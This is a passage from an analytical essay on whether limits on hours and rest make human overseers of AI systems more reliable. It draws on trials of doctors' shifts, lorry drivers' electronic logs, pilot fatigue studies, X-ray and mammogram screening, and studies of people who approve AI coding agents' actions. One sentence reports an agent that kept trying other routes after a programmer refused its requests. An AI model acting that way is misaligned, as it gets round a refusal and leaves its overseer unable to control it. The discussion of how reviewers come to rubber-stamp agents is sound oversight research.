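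With these invented figures, a company that can afford only one change should improve the screen. But rest adds 12 percentage points with the poor screen and 22 with the good one, so spending on better systems strengthens the case for rested overseers. One exception is a system safe enough to need no overseer. Another is a system that fails so rarely that its operators stop paying attention, as Htin notes they do when the technology usually works. Those operators may need shorter watches or a different job more than sleep.

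Green also recognises that working conditions matter, and is quoted in a University of Michigan news item (Hindi, 2025, *Green*) as saying that overseers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements in which reviewers cannot exercise independent judgement, and gives lack of time as one cause. It recommends testing whether reviewers have the time, expertise, evidence and authority they need. Such tests should use the rosters people actually work, including night shifts.

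Green's argument therefore supports questioning the requirement for human oversight more than it supports keeping the requirement and ignoring overseers' working conditions. A government that keeps the requirement has an interest in whether overseers are alert. A staffing requirement might even reduce the false reassurance that concerns Green. At present an agency can satisfy its critics cheaply by naming a reviewer. If it had to pay for enough rested reviewers, it would have more reason to ask whether the algorithm was worth using.

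## Whether limits on hours reduce errors

Paying for more overseers is worthwhile only if legal limits on hours reduce mistakes. Most evidence that long hours cause accidents comes from comparing long shifts with short ones. Rogers's 2004 review, for example, reports that accident rates rise after nine hours of work, double after 12 and triple by 16.

Studies of actual limits on hours have mostly found smaller effects than those figures suggest, or none, partly because other things changed too. To calculate the effect the figures suggest, suppose each of the first nine hours of a shift carries a risk of 1, and the risk then climbs steadily to 2 in the twelfth hour and 3 in the sixteenth. The risks add up to 24.5 in a 16-hour shift and 16 in two eight-hour shifts, so splitting the shift would prevent 35 percent of the accidents if nothing else changed.

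### Two trials of trainee doctors' hours

Trainee doctors in American hospitals often worked 30-hour shifts in the 1980s. In 2003 the organisation that accredits their training limited them to 80 hours a week, averaged over four weeks, and to shifts of 24 hours plus four hours to hand over patients, according to the trial protocol *Development of the individualised Comparative Effectiveness of Models Optimizing Patient Safety*. In 2011 it cut the maximum shift for first-year trainees to 16 hours.

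Two large trials then tested whether these limits protected patients. Researchers randomly assigned whole training programmes either to the 2011 rules or to flexible rules, which set no maximum shift length and no minimum time off between shifts. The 80-hour week applied to both groups, so neither trial tested the effect of removing all limits on hours.

The first trial, called FIRST, covered 117 general surgery programmes in 2014–15. Karl Bilimoria and colleagues published the results, based on 138,691 patients, in 2016. Within 30 days of surgery, 9.1 percent of patients in the flexible programmes died or had a serious complication, compared with 9.0 percent in the standard programmes. The confidence interval included an increase of about half a percentage point under flexible rules.

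The second, iCOMPARE, covered 63 internal medicine programmes in 2015–16. It was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new arrangement is worse than the old one by more than a margin chosen in advance. The margin here was one percentage point of 30-day mortality, measured from the insurance claims of patients on Medicare, the public programme mainly for older people. Mortality fell from 12.6 to 12.5 percent in the flexible programmes and from 12.7 to 12.2 percent in the standard ones. The flexible programmes therefore did worse by

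(12.5 − 12.6) − (12.2 − 12.7) = 0.4 percentage points

which could easily be chance. The upper confidence limit was 0.93 points, just inside the margin. Jeffrey Silber, who led this part of the trial, called the results "reassuring evidence" in a news release from Penn Medicine. They are reassuring about a large increase in deaths. But a difference of 0.9 points would mean nine more deaths among every 1,000 patients, and the trial could not exclude it. Nor could it show that flexible rules were no worse for readmissions within 30 days or for very long hospital stays.

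A separate part of iCOMPARE measured sleep with monitors that first-year trainees wore for about two weeks. Physician's Weekly (2019) reported that 205 trainees under flexible rules slept an average of 6.85 hours a day, 11 minutes less than the 7.03 hours averaged by 193 trainees under standard rules. Trainees on long shifts lost sleep at work but made it up on other days. The trial therefore compared patient deaths under two groups of doctors who slept almost the same amount on average, although those on long shifts must have been short of sleep at particular times.

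### What other studies of doctors add

*The impact of shortening shifts of physicians during their residency on patients* (Daitch, Poran and Leibovici, 2025) reviewed 108 studies, only eight of them randomised trials. In its pooled analysis of studies of limits of 16 hours or less, the odds of a patient dying within 30 days were 16 percent lower with the shorter shifts. On its own, this result would strongly support limits.

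Shift limits probably did not cause the whole reduction. If mortality is 12.5 percent under long shifts, cutting the odds by 16 percent lowers it to 10.7 percent, a fall of 1.8 percentage points. That is almost twice the largest effect compatible with iCOMPARE. Many of the observational studies compared hospitals before and after a rule change, and patient survival also improved for other reasons over those years. Daitch and colleagues had only unadjusted data, so they could not correct for differences between the patients.

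The meta-analysis found lower mortality outside surgery with shorter shifts when it combined all shift limits, but the effect disappeared once it excluded studies that lasted more than five years. In the randomised trials, the pooled risk of death was 2 percent higher with shorter shifts, with a confidence interval from no change to 5 percent higher. Shorter shifts had no clear effect on complications.

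The evidence is more favourable to limits on hours when researchers observed errors directly. Daitch and colleagues cite one cohort study and two randomised trials in intensive care units that linked shorter shifts to fewer serious medical errors. But the larger ROSTERS trial later found more errors with shorter shifts, and the results were worse where each doctor had more patients.

The doctors themselves seem to benefit. A study by Weaver and colleagues, included in the same review, compared first-year trainees before and after the 2011 rules. Car crashes fell by 24 percent, injuries from needles and other sharp instruments by more than 40 percent, and lapses of attention by 18 percent. The study was not randomised, so some of the improvement may have other causes. But a doctor driving home after a 28-hour shift has nobody to catch a mistake, while on the ward nurses, pharmacists and senior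 doctors may catch it.

### Lorry drivers and electronic logs

American lorry drivers used to record their hours mostly on paper, where they could easily hide extra driving. From December 2017 most had to use an electronic logging device connected to the engine. The limits on their hours stayed the same, so the change tested the effect of stricter enforcement. According to Walton College's *New Research Questions Benefits of Federally Mandated Truck Monitoring Devices*, the US Department of Transportation had predicted that the mandate would prevent 1,844 crashes and 26 deaths a year.

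In *Unintended responses to IT-enabled monitoring*, Scott, Balthrop and Miller (2021) used data on about four million roadside inspections and all federally recordable crashes from January 2017 to September 2018. Many large companies already had electronic logging devices, while small firms and self-employed drivers mostly had to install them. This let the researchers compare companies that had to change a lot with those that had to change little.

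FreightWaves' *Research reveals mixed ELD safety effects* reports that compliance with the hours limits improved considerably, but crashes did not fall among small firms and self-employed drivers. Firms with two to 20 lorries had 9 percent more crashes, according to Heavy Duty Trucking. Citations for unsafe driving rose among companies of all sizes, and most among small and medium-sized ones that had not used electronic logging devices before.

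Scott and colleagues explain this with the idea of offence displacement, from criminology: when the authorities make one offence harder to commit, people may commit another. Many drivers earn money by the mile. Suppose a driver used to cover 720 miles by driving for 12 hours at 60 miles an hour and recording only 11. Once the device enforces the 11-hour limit, covering the same distance requires an average of

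720 / 11 = 65.5 miles an hour

The driver now obeys the hours limit but has a reason to speed. A shorter day may leave them less tired, but faster driving can cancel the benefit.

Other data conflict with part of this account. Steve Bryan, who ran the data firm Vigillo, said in CCJ's *An alternative take on speeding violation rates under the ELD mandate* that speeding violations fell dramatically across the industry. Bryan compared the eight months before strict enforcement began on 1 April 2018 with the eight months after. The mandate already applied for more than three months of the earlier period, and the two periods covered different parts of the year. The industry-wide total could also have fallen even if speeding violations at small firms rose. Bryan did not dispute the findings on crashes.

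An earlier study, by Cantor and colleagues in 2009, found fewer crashes at companies with more electronic logs. But those companies had chosen to install them, and careful companies were probably more likely to do so. The mandate is a better test because it also covered companies that would not have chosen the devices. The main weakness of the mandate study is that it followed drivers for only about nine months after the rule began. Drivers may later have found safer ways to adapt, or companies may have changed how they paid drivers.

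### Pilots who comply with the limits

EU lawmakers told the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) to monitor whether limits on pilots' duty time keep crews alert enough. EASA commissioned two phases of research on crews flying ordinary rosters, but neither measured errors or accidents.

The first phase covered 24 airlines, according to TravelDailyNews. EASA's *Effectiveness of Flight Time Limitation (FTL) Report* explains that this phase found high fatigue was more likely on night duties and on duties that finished late. EASA concluded that numerical limits alone could not prevent high fatigue on night flights. The EU then extended a requirement for fatigue risk management from night duties longer than 10 hours to all night duties and late arrivals.

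*Effectiveness of Flight Time Limitations (FTL2.0)* (Roelen, Marsman and van Drongelen, 2025) reports the second phase, which examined other demanding duties, such as those longer than 13 hours that start at a favourable time of day. Crew members rated their sleepiness on a nine-point scale. The researchers counted a score of 7 or more as high fatigue and concentrated on the start of the aircraft's final descent.

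High fatigue became more likely as duties got longer and included more flights. The probability was highest, at close to 70 percent, on overnight duties of more than 11 hours by crews whose body clocks were between time zones, though the study included few such duties. When duties started at a favourable time, their length affected fatigue much more than the exact starting time did. These results support the EU's practice of setting shorter limits for crews who make many flights or have crossed time zones.

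The most consistent predictor of fatigue was how much someone had slept in the previous 24 hours. EU rules aim to keep crews called in from standby at home from being awake for more than 18 hours. High fatigue was fairly rare among these crews, and it depended more on how much they had slept than on how long they had been awake. Roelen and colleagues therefore doubt that the 18-hour cap protects someone who has slept badly.

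Naps during flights complicate the results. Pilots may take "controlled rest", a short break that can include sleep, while a colleague flies the aircraft. Under the rules, these breaks are meant for unexpected tiredness, but pilots took almost 30 percent of them because they expected to become tired. Pilots took controlled rest in 43 percent of the 13-hour duties that ran past 2 a.m., but in only 23 percent of long daytime duties. This may explain why high fatigue at the descent was less likely on the duties that ended later, although there were few of those duties. Some rosters that comply with the limits may be tolerable only because crews nap on board.

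ASDNews' *Effectiveness of Flight Time Limitation for Aircrew Members* (2025) announced that the second phase of the study had "validated the current regulatory approach". The study supports the structure of the rules, but it had no comparison group of crews working without limits, so it could not measure how much fatigue the limits prevent.

Roelen and colleagues also argue that tighter limits could be ineffective, because fatigue depends on so many interacting factors, and that airlines should tailor their precautions to each operation. This is only partly convincing, because high fatigue was more common on longer duties in their own data, and they accept in the same report that restricting both duty length and the number of flights would make it less likely. A lower maximum might be a crude measure, and it would stop some flights on which the crew would have been alert, but it would probably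 reduce fatigue on the longest duties.

Reports of fatigue in European aviation rose steadily between 2019 and 2024, according to Aviation Today's *EASA report exposes safety reporting divide and rising aircrew fatigue concerns*. Limits on hours did not stop crews from getting tired. But the increase is poor evidence that fatigue got worse, because crews may have become more willing to report it.

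### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what each rule changed. In iCOMPARE, removing the limits on shifts changed average sleep by only 11 minutes a day, so even a strong link between sleep and errors would have produced only a small difference in errors. The Weaver study measured car crashes and lapses of attention, which are likely to reflect how tired a doctor is at the time. A trainee can average seven hours of sleep over two weeks and still be dangerously tired at the end of a night awake.

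More sleep does not guarantee a visible benefit to patients either. AHRQ PSNet, a US government site on patient safety, summarises a randomised trial at two teaching hospitals in which some trainees had protected time to sleep during long shifts. They slept more and were less tired, by both their own ratings and objective tests, but their patients did no better.

The outcome may have been too rare or too remote from the mistake. Suppose tired trainees' errors cause one in every 100 hospital deaths, and a shift limit prevents half of those. With mortality of 12.5 percent, the limit would save

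12.5 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.06 percentage points

or about six lives for every 10,000 patients. A hospital would want to save them, but iCOMPARE could rule out only differences of more than 0.93 points, about 15 times as large. Researchers who observe doctors and count serious errors have many more events to work with, including errors that colleagues correct before they harm anyone. The drawback is that a fall in errors may mean a smaller fall in deaths.

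People also hurry when a rule gives them less time for the same work. The lorry drivers had a financial reason to hurry. Doctors on shorter shifts may have to see the same patients in fewer hours, unless the hospital hires someone to take over part of the work. Such rules reduce errors only if being less tired prevents more errors than rushing causes.

Shorter shifts also mean more handovers. In FIRST, 46 percent of surgical trainees under standard rules reported handing over patients with unresolved problems, compared with 32 percent under flexible rules. About 13 percent reported leaving during an operation, compared with 7 percent. The colleague who takes over may be rested but does not know the patient. In the earlier calculation, splitting a 16-hour shift in two reduced the total risk by 8.5 units but added a handover, which would cancel the benefit if it caused as many mistakes as 8.5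 ordinary hours of work. Handovers cannot explain the results for lorry drivers, who normally keep the same load.

The accrediting organisation later withdrew the 16-hour limit, partly because of concerns about handovers and continuity of care. That decision fits the evidence on patients better than the evidence on the doctors' safety.

There is good evidence that very long shifts make people tired, and reasonable evidence that shortening them protects workers. The trials do not show that a stricter shift limit saves patients when a weekly limit already applies. They compared a 16-hour maximum with shifts of 24 hours or more, so they are little help in choosing between eight and 12 hours. As a precaution, a legislature could reasonably set an outer limit on hours and require enough rest for a full night's sleep. It would have much less reason to expect each further hour it cut to reduce errors,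 especially if people had to finish the same work in less time.

### Whether fatigue risk management systems do better

Supporters of these systems can cite the EU pilots as evidence that limits leave serious fatigue in place, but whether an FRMS removes that fatigue is a separate question. Sprajcer and colleagues screened 2,129 records on fatigue management and reviewed 231 documents. Only five evaluated a whole system, and only two of these explicitly covered a risk assessment, which the reviewers consider the core of an FRMS. The other three covered broader fatigue management programmes. The table gives the results of all five.

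| Workers | How researchers evaluated the system | Sleep and alertness | Errors and accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian firefighters | Random assignment of fire stations to a programme or none | Better sleep and less daytime sleepiness, by self-report | Not measured |
| Surgical intensive care nurses | Before and after | Less fatigue and sleepiness, by self-report | No results in the review |
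| Professional drivers in Canada and the US | Before and after | Better sleep, by self-report and wrist monitors | Fewer microsleeps, near misses, traffic offences and accidents, taken together |
| Long-haul flight crews | FRMS flights against flights under ordinary limits, 80 in total | No worse for sleep in flight, test performance and fatigue ratings | No accident measure |
| Staff at 12 road transport organisations | Interviews | Not measured | Some organisations reported improved safety |

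The firefighter trial has the best design, because random assignment makes it unlikely that the stations with the programme differed from the others at the start. But the firefighters knew whether they were in the programme, which included blackout blinds, sleep advice and a nap policy. People who have just received such help may report better sleep partly because the researchers expect it. The nurses' study has the same weakness and no comparison group. It also collected data from wrist monitors, but the conference abstract that the review used did not include them.

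Only the study of drivers measured safety on the job before and after the programme. Its results are encouraging, but it counted accidents together with microsleeps and near misses, which are much more common. It also had no comparison group, so some of the improvement may have come from changes in traffic, routes or staff. The programme included home screening for sleep disorders, and if treating them produced most of the benefit, an employer that only scored its rosters could not expect the same result.

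Sprajcer and colleagues conclude from the airline study that flights under an FRMS were as safe as those under ordinary limits. The measurements support a narrower conclusion, that crews slept and performed about as well. If one flight in 100,000 ended in an accident, researchers would expect

80 / 100,000 = 0.0008 accidents

among the 80 flights. No study of that size could compare accident rates. It does show that some airlines can exceed a fixed limit without making their crews measurably more tired, which is what an FRMS has to achieve under aviation law.

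In the interviews, benefits such as better safety, higher morale and a competitive advantage each came up at only two to six of the 12 organisations. Managers who have spent money on a system also have a reason to speak well of it.

There is more research on the separate parts of an FRMS. The review reports that checking rosters in advance is likely to reduce fatigue and injuries, that fatigue models can predict risk, and that training and naps during shifts can help. It found only one study of fatigue reporting systems, in which reports revealed hazards the organisation had not known about. Sprajcer and colleagues infer that the parts will also work together, as they do in safety management systems for other hazards. This is plausible but depends on managers acting on what they learn.

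Drew Dawson, who helped to develop the approach, co-wrote the review, but it still estimated in 2021 that definitive evidence would take another five to ten years. Later reviews give little sign that this evidence now exists. *Injury prevention in fatigue-prone nursing environments* describes direct evaluation of whole systems as limited, and *Occupational and Driving Challenges Within Sleep Medicine*, from 2025, calls for research into whether whole systems work.

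There is therefore some evidence that an FRMS improves sleep and alertness, but very little that it prevents accidents. No study in the review shows that it prevents more accidents than fixed limits do. The comparison of flights took place in an industry with strict basic limits, experienced regulators and good data. It supports letting capable organisations depart from a limit when they can show that their people stay alert, but it gives a legislature no reason to expect that an FRMS would work as well for an employer that had never had limits.

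## Whether evidence from other jobs applies to AI overseers

Evidence about lost sleep applies to AI overseers much as it does to other workers, because being awake for 20 hours impairs people in any job. Evidence about how long people can watch a screen or how many cases they can check is harder to apply, because those limits depend on the task.

No published study appears to have measured fatigue among people legally designated to oversee an AI system. The EU AI Act's oversight duties will not apply before December 2027, so few organisations have had to designate anyone under the Act. At the 2025 seminar that Langer and colleagues organised, experts were still discussing how to measure whether oversight works. Lawmakers therefore have to rely on studies of people who do similar work, mainly airport X-ray screeners, specialists who read screening mammograms, and programmers who approve what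 AI agents do.

### Airport X-ray screeners

EU law normally requires baggage screeners to stop reviewing images after 20 minutes. The limit seems to come from laboratory research on vigilance, according to an airport security expert cited in *Time on task and task load in visual inspection* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2023). Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2020) had screeners inspect simulated baggage for 60 minutes, some with a 10-minute break after every 20 minutes and some without. Performance did not fall in either group, but the screeners without breaks reported more distress.

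The 2023 study tested longer sessions at a working airport for 18 weeks. The researchers randomly assigned screeners to keep the 20-minute limit or to work for up to 60 minutes, and analysed results from 19 and 22 people. The airport's software inserted test threats into the images. Screeners with longer sessions detected 85.5 percent of these threats, and those who kept the 20-minute limit detected 85.7 percent.

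These figures still leave room for a meaningful difference. Individual detection rates had a standard deviation of 7 percentage points in both groups, so the standard error of the difference is

√(7²/22 + 7²/19) = 2.2 percentage points

and longer sessions could plausibly have lowered detection by about 4 points or raised it by as much. The longer sessions also averaged only 35 minutes, because screeners could stop when they felt tired and outside events cut many sessions short. An airport that made everyone work the full hour might get worse results.

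In the longer sessions, detection held steady when screeners worked at a low or average pace, but those working at a high pace sped up as the session went on and missed more threats. Buser and colleagues describe a similar pattern in a 2016 airport study by Meuter and Lacherez. Screeners in that study who handled more than 5.4 images a minute missed 6 percent of threats at first, 8 percent after 20 minutes and 13 percent after 30. Buser and colleagues think that people save effort, without quite deciding to, by searching each image for less time.

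A much larger study found a small decline in detection even within the legal limit. *Performance of X-ray baggage screeners in different work environments* (Latscha, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2024) analysed 642,035 test images that 1,482 screeners saw over two years, mostly in sessions of up to about 20 minutes. Each standard deviation of extra time on task lowered the odds of detection by 2.6 percent, which would reduce a detection rate of 87 percent by about 0.3 percentage points. Again, the decline was steeper when screeners had more bags to check. Working in a quiet room away from the checkpoint raised detection by 1.14 points, and differences between individual screeners were larger than any of these effects.

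This is better evidence for a limit that depends on pace than for a fixed limit of 20 minutes. A law could, for example, let people review images for 40 minutes at three a minute but for only 20 minutes at six a minute. Buser and colleagues suggest allowing 30 to 40 minutes, provided that studies at other airports and at noisier checkpoints get similar results. The 15 of their screeners who answered a survey found it hard to continue after about 39 minutes, on average.

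Neither study covers the middle of the night. Buser and colleagues analysed sessions between 4 a.m. and 8 p.m., and Latscha and colleagues left out images from 10 p.m. to 3 a.m. because so few people were screening then. A reviewer working at 3 a.m. may need a break sooner than either study suggests.

### Breast-cancer screening

In England, two specialists read each woman's mammograms, usually in batches of about 35 women. If readers become less attentive during a batch and both follow the same order, they will be least attentive to the same women. The AI Act's two-person check has the same weakness when both reviewers tire at the same time. In *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016) tested a simple remedy in which the second reader worked through the batch in reverse order.

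The trial covered 1,194,147 women and 360 readers at 46 screening centres. A computer randomly assigned the two readers of each batch to work through it in the same order or in opposite orders. Readers found cancer in 0.88 percent of women when the orders were opposite and 0.87 percent when they were the same. The researchers had hoped to find one extra cancer per 2,000 women, or 0.05 percentage points. The confidence interval for the difference ran from −0.02 to 0.04 points, so an improvement of that size is unlikely.

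The remedy probably failed because readers' performance didn't decline over a batch. In an exploratory analysis, they were about as likely to detect cancer in the fortieth case as in the first. But reading 40 cases takes only 20 to 30 minutes, about when the vigilance decrement appears in laboratory studies, and many readers go through several batches in a row.

A follow-up, *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024), used the same trial's data to examine longer sessions of up to 200 cases, over two hours' work for most readers, without a break of 20 minutes or more. The researchers also counted cancers found within three years of a clear result, to estimate how many the readers had missed. As sessions went on, the share of cancers detected did not fall. Readers got faster, from 74 seconds a case to 55, and the share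 of women they wanted to recall for more tests dropped from 4.66 to 3.24 percent.

In terms of signal detection theory, the readers' sensitivity stayed about the same while their criterion became stricter. This did little harm in England, probably because the extra women recalled early on had very slight signs of cancer and nearly all turned out to be healthy. A stricter criterion can do more harm elsewhere. Norwegian records on 610,104 women show that over the first 100 cases of a session, false recalls fell by 10 per 1,000 women and detected cancers by 0.2 per 1,000, or 50 fewer false recalls for each cancer no longer detected. The Norwegian data don't include missed cancers, and radiologists may have set difficult cases aside for later, so the decline in detection may have another cause.

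An AI deployer would have to decide whether to accept one more missed problem in return for 50 fewer false alarms. A bank might accept one more missed fraud to avoid wrongly blocking 50 customers. A gas company would probably rather investigate 50 false alarms than miss one leak.

The trial did not record how many hours readers had worked that day, how many breaks they took or how tired they felt. Other studies of radiologists suggest that long days lead to more errors even if a long session does not. According to the review *Fatigue in radiology*, Ruutiainen and colleagues checked 8,062 images read by 10 trainees on shifts of more than 10 hours. The trainee's reading differed seriously from the final one in 2 percent of reports from the last two hours and 1 percent of earlier ones. Hanna and colleagues examined 2.9 million scans and found more major discrepancies on longer shifts, with heavier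 workloads and later in a shift.

Neither study assigned shifts at random, and scans that arrive late in a shift may be harder to read. Still, the results are compatible with the breast-screening data, because a radiologist could read 200 mammograms accurately in one morning and make more mistakes in the eleventh hour of a shift. For work of this kind, lawmakers have more reason to limit shift length than to require a break every 20 minutes.

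### Why the decline is smaller than in the laboratory

One reason Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest for why mammogram readers did better than laboratory volunteers is that a mammogram stays on the screen until the reader makes a decision, whereas the double step of Mackworth's pointer lasted only a moment. A volunteer whose mind wandered for ten seconds would miss any double step in that time, but a distracted mammogram reader would just take ten seconds longer over the case.

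Readers also choose their own pace and can stop when they need to. They see varied images and know that a mistake could lead to a death, while volunteers in an experiment know that nobody has cancer. X-ray screeners' software tells them at once whether they found an inserted threat, and this kind of feedback helped Mackworth's watchers.

The warehouse operator who watches robots overnight has few of these advantages. Two robots may nearly collide and move apart within seconds. If the operator pauses the robots to think, the work stops. The operator also sees much the same picture all night and may never learn of a missed fault. A company that relies on continuous monitoring therefore has little reason to be reassured by the good results from breast screening.

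Radar watching is a closer comparison, but researchers have rarely studied it outside laboratories. In 2024, Taylor-Phillips and colleagues found only four earlier studies of the vigilance decrement in real work, two of them on radar. A 1944 Royal Air Force report found that operators detected fewer submarines after 30 minutes and fewer aircraft after 45, but it did not give the number of operators. The other radar study found no decline among 16 operators who watched live air traffic mixed with simulated aircraft. This evidence makes regular relief a sensible precaution, but it does not establish whether monitors should be relieved every 30 minutes or every 60.

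AI providers could make continuous monitoring more like reading mammograms. For example, the warehouse software could keep a clip of every near-collision on the screen until the operator has dealt with it. An operator who looked away for a moment would then see the event late instead of missing it. This works only if the software can detect a near-collision and a short delay does no harm, so operators would still have to watch for faults that the software does not detect.

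### People who approve AI agents' work

Coding agents are AI systems that write and run code. Many ask the user's permission before they run a command, and some submit finished code for a person to review. Most users are not legally designated overseers, but they are the best-studied example of people checking large numbers of AI actions.

The clearest experiment is in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A research company had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks with an agent and, partway through, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked only 13.6 percent of these commands. The rate was about 17 percent for commands that appeared early in a session and about 5 percent for those that came after 50 or more requests.

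The decline is far steeper than any in the screening studies, but preventing it would not make the testers good overseers. If frequent breaks kept them all at their early level, they would still approve 83 of every 100 dangerous commands. The decline may also partly reflect who got as far as a fiftieth request, since people who click quickly reach it sooner.

The testers were not working on their own code, which may have made them less careful. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it was explaining why it would replace most permission requests with an automatic check. But ordinary users behave similarly, approving 97 percent of permission requests. When the agent presents a plan for the work, users reject it 39 percent of the time. They can evidently say no to an agent, though a plan may also give them more to disagree with.

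People seem to become more lenient over months as well. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code from AI agents in public software projects over about seven months. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1 percent in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8 percent in the second half. The number of comments on specific lines of code fell by 22 percent from reviewers' earliest reviews to their latest. Those whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most.

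Yu and colleagues think habit under a growing workload is the most likely explanation. They point out that the proposed changes did not get smaller, and that approval of code written by people fell in the same projects. But the fall in approval of people's code also fits a simpler explanation, that the agents improved. Their developers updated them during the study, and better code would deserve more approvals and fewer comments. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure code quality, so they could not tell whether the reviewers let more faults through.

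In the interviews and survey for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), programmers described giving up on reviewing the information an agent gave them because of time pressure, tiredness or too much detail. Some clicked through familiar requests without much thought. One kept refusing an agent's requests, but the agent would try another route, and the programmer could no longer tell whether it was respecting the refusal.

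Many failures of user review come from the way agents request approval. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling people's files and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, users had let the agent act without asking, often because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, the request did not show what the command would do to the files. Being well rested does not help a person spot the danger in a script when they approve it without seeing its contents.

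None of these studies compared people's decisions with their hours worked, the time of day or how much they had slept. The studies give lawmakers good reason to worry about the number and quality of requests, but no basis for choosing a maximum shift length.

### Fatigue, boredom, habit and over-trust

Rest would not solve all these problems, because boredom can make even a light workload feel tiring. For *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), Faas, Dargasz and colleagues spent three months following eight university tutors who reviewed students' conversations with an AI learning assistant. The tutors had to comment on at least five conversations a week. They generally found the workload manageable but called the job "boring", "tiring" and "like a chore".

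The quota was so small that more time off would hardly have helped. The tutors mainly complained that they could not tell whether their comments changed anything. The researchers later added a filter that let tutors choose which conversations to review, and a way to share interesting ones with colleagues. Tutors liked both features but remained unsure whether their work mattered. Faas and colleagues studied how the tutors experienced the job but did not measure their sleep or how many errors they missed.

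Some frustration comes from having too much to check in the time allowed. In the workshops for *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, participants had 20 minutes to check an AI system's marks for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. They often tried to check every answer but found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the system's typical weaknesses or concentrate on borderline cases. An employer could make this job more bearable by telling overseers which cases to check and giving them enough time to do it.

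Over-trust has a different cause again. *Balancing Automation and Human Oversight* (Saghafian, Alsos and colleagues, 2025), a small review of research on automated systems, describes how people pay less attention as a system becomes more reliable. This can happen even to well-rested people, and it may get worse as the system improves. Some of this drop in attention is reasonable, since checking a good system as closely as a bad one wastes time. It becomes over-trust when the overseer relies on the system more than its record justifies.

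A deployer could partly separate these causes by planting errors and tracking how often overseers catch them. Suppose overseers catch 90 percent at the start of a shift and 80 percent at the end. Six months later, they catch 75 percent at the start and 65 percent at the end. The rate falls 10 points during each shift and recovers by the next, which suggests fatigue. The rate at the start of a shift has also fallen 15 points over six months, despite rest between shifts, which suggests habit, boredom or over-trust. Shorter shifts could recover at most the 10 points lost during each shift.

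The deployer would have to change the work to recover the other 15. Yu and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers, having someone else check long runs of approvals, and showing reviewers changes in their approval rates alongside data on later defects.

### Which roles a rule should cover

The table shows which fatigue rules suit each kind of oversight. No field study has measured these overseers directly, so the recommendations for monitoring and alerts depend mainly on general research into sleep and vigilance and on similar regulated jobs.

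| Oversight role | Closest regulated job | Rules with reasonable support | Rules with weak support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous monitoring of a dangerous system | Pipeline or nuclear control-room operator | Maximum hours, minimum rest and regular relief from the screen | An exact number of minutes before relief |
| Response to urgent alerts | Pipeline controller | Maximum hours, minimum rest and a workload review | A limit on unbroken time at the screen |
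| Fast review of images | X-ray screener | A limit on pace, breaks when needed and an outer limit on the working day | The same 20-minute limit at every pace |
| Review of decisions that can wait | No close match | Enough time for each case | Special limits on hours |
| Approval of an AI agent's routine actions | No close match | Fewer, clearer requests and rotation | Limits on hours as the main safeguard |

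The strictest rules should cover the gas network operator, because the job is almost the same as a pipeline controller's, whether or not the alarm software uses AI. It would be odd for the law to guarantee only one of them time for eight hours' sleep.

When overseers respond to alerts, the main danger is that they will be asleep, slow or busy when one arrives. Even someone who is awake needs time to work out what is happening. Saghafian and colleagues cite research showing that people in automated cars often needed about 27 seconds to switch from another task and take control. A deployer should therefore test how quickly overseers respond at night as well as during the day.

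Jobs that involve reviewing cases differ too much for a single rule to fit them well. A radiologist may have to check an AI reading of a brain scan at 4 a.m., before surgery. That radiologist needs the same protection from exhaustion as someone who responds to alarms. A recruiter checking AI scores of job applicants can finish in the morning, and needs a limit on cases per hour more than a shorter shift.

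Like the American nuclear rule, the law should define these roles by what a person does and how soon a mistake could cause harm, rather than by job title. A programmer who approves an agent's edits to a website can usually undo a mistake the next day. But if the same agent can change settings on a power grid, the person who approves its actions overnight is doing a control-room operator's job and should be covered by the same rules on hours and rest.

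## Whether hours limits work without more staff

When a law shortens overseers' hours, the employer can either hire people to cover the lost hours or give existing staff more work per hour. A trial of trainee doctors' shifts shows that the second option can go badly wrong.

### Shorter shifts with more patients per doctor

*Effect on Patient Safety of a Resident Physician Schedule without 24-Hour Shifts* (Landrigan, Rahman and colleagues, 2020) reports the ROSTERS trial, which ran in six American children's intensive care units from 2013 to 2017. Trainee doctors regularly worked shifts of 24 hours or more under the old schedule, and rotated through day and night shifts of at most 16 hours under the new one. Each unit spent a year on each schedule, in random order, and the researchers used data from the last eight months of each year.

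Physicians followed the trainees around the clock, for 72,102 hours in all, while nurses checked patients' charts. Two doctors who did not know which schedule applied then judged each suspected error.

Under the new schedule, the doctors' average working week fell from 68.4 hours to 61.9, and their sleep rose from 49.1 hours a week to 52.9. The share of 24-hour periods with less than four hours' sleep fell from 25 to 9 percent, and the doctors did better on tests of alertness. But they made 97.1 serious errors per 1,000 patient-days, compared with 79.0 under the old schedule. The raw increase was 23 percent, and the increase was 53 percent in the trial's main analysis, which adjusted for differences between hospitals and periods.

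The number of patients per trainee had also risen, from 6.7 to 8.8. Landrigan and colleagues cite evidence that safety may suffer when an intensive care doctor has more than seven patients, so they repeated the analysis, adjusting for workload. In the table, a figure above 1 means more errors with shorter shifts.

| Analysis | Relative risk of a serious error with shorter shifts |
|---|---|
| No adjustment for workload | 1.53 |
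| Adjusted for the exact number of patients per trainee | 0.54 |
| Adjusted, with workload divided into four bands | 0.74 |
| Adjusted, with workload divided into three bands | 1.32 |

Shorter shifts appear to cut errors by almost half when the analysis adjusts for the exact number of patients, but to increase errors by a third when it groups patient numbers into three bands. Because the results depend so much on this statistical choice, they cannot establish what shorter shifts would have done at a constant workload. *Formal guidelines from an expert panel*, French advice on staffing intensive care units, states that the difference between the schedules disappeared after adjustment, but these figures do not support so firm a conclusion.

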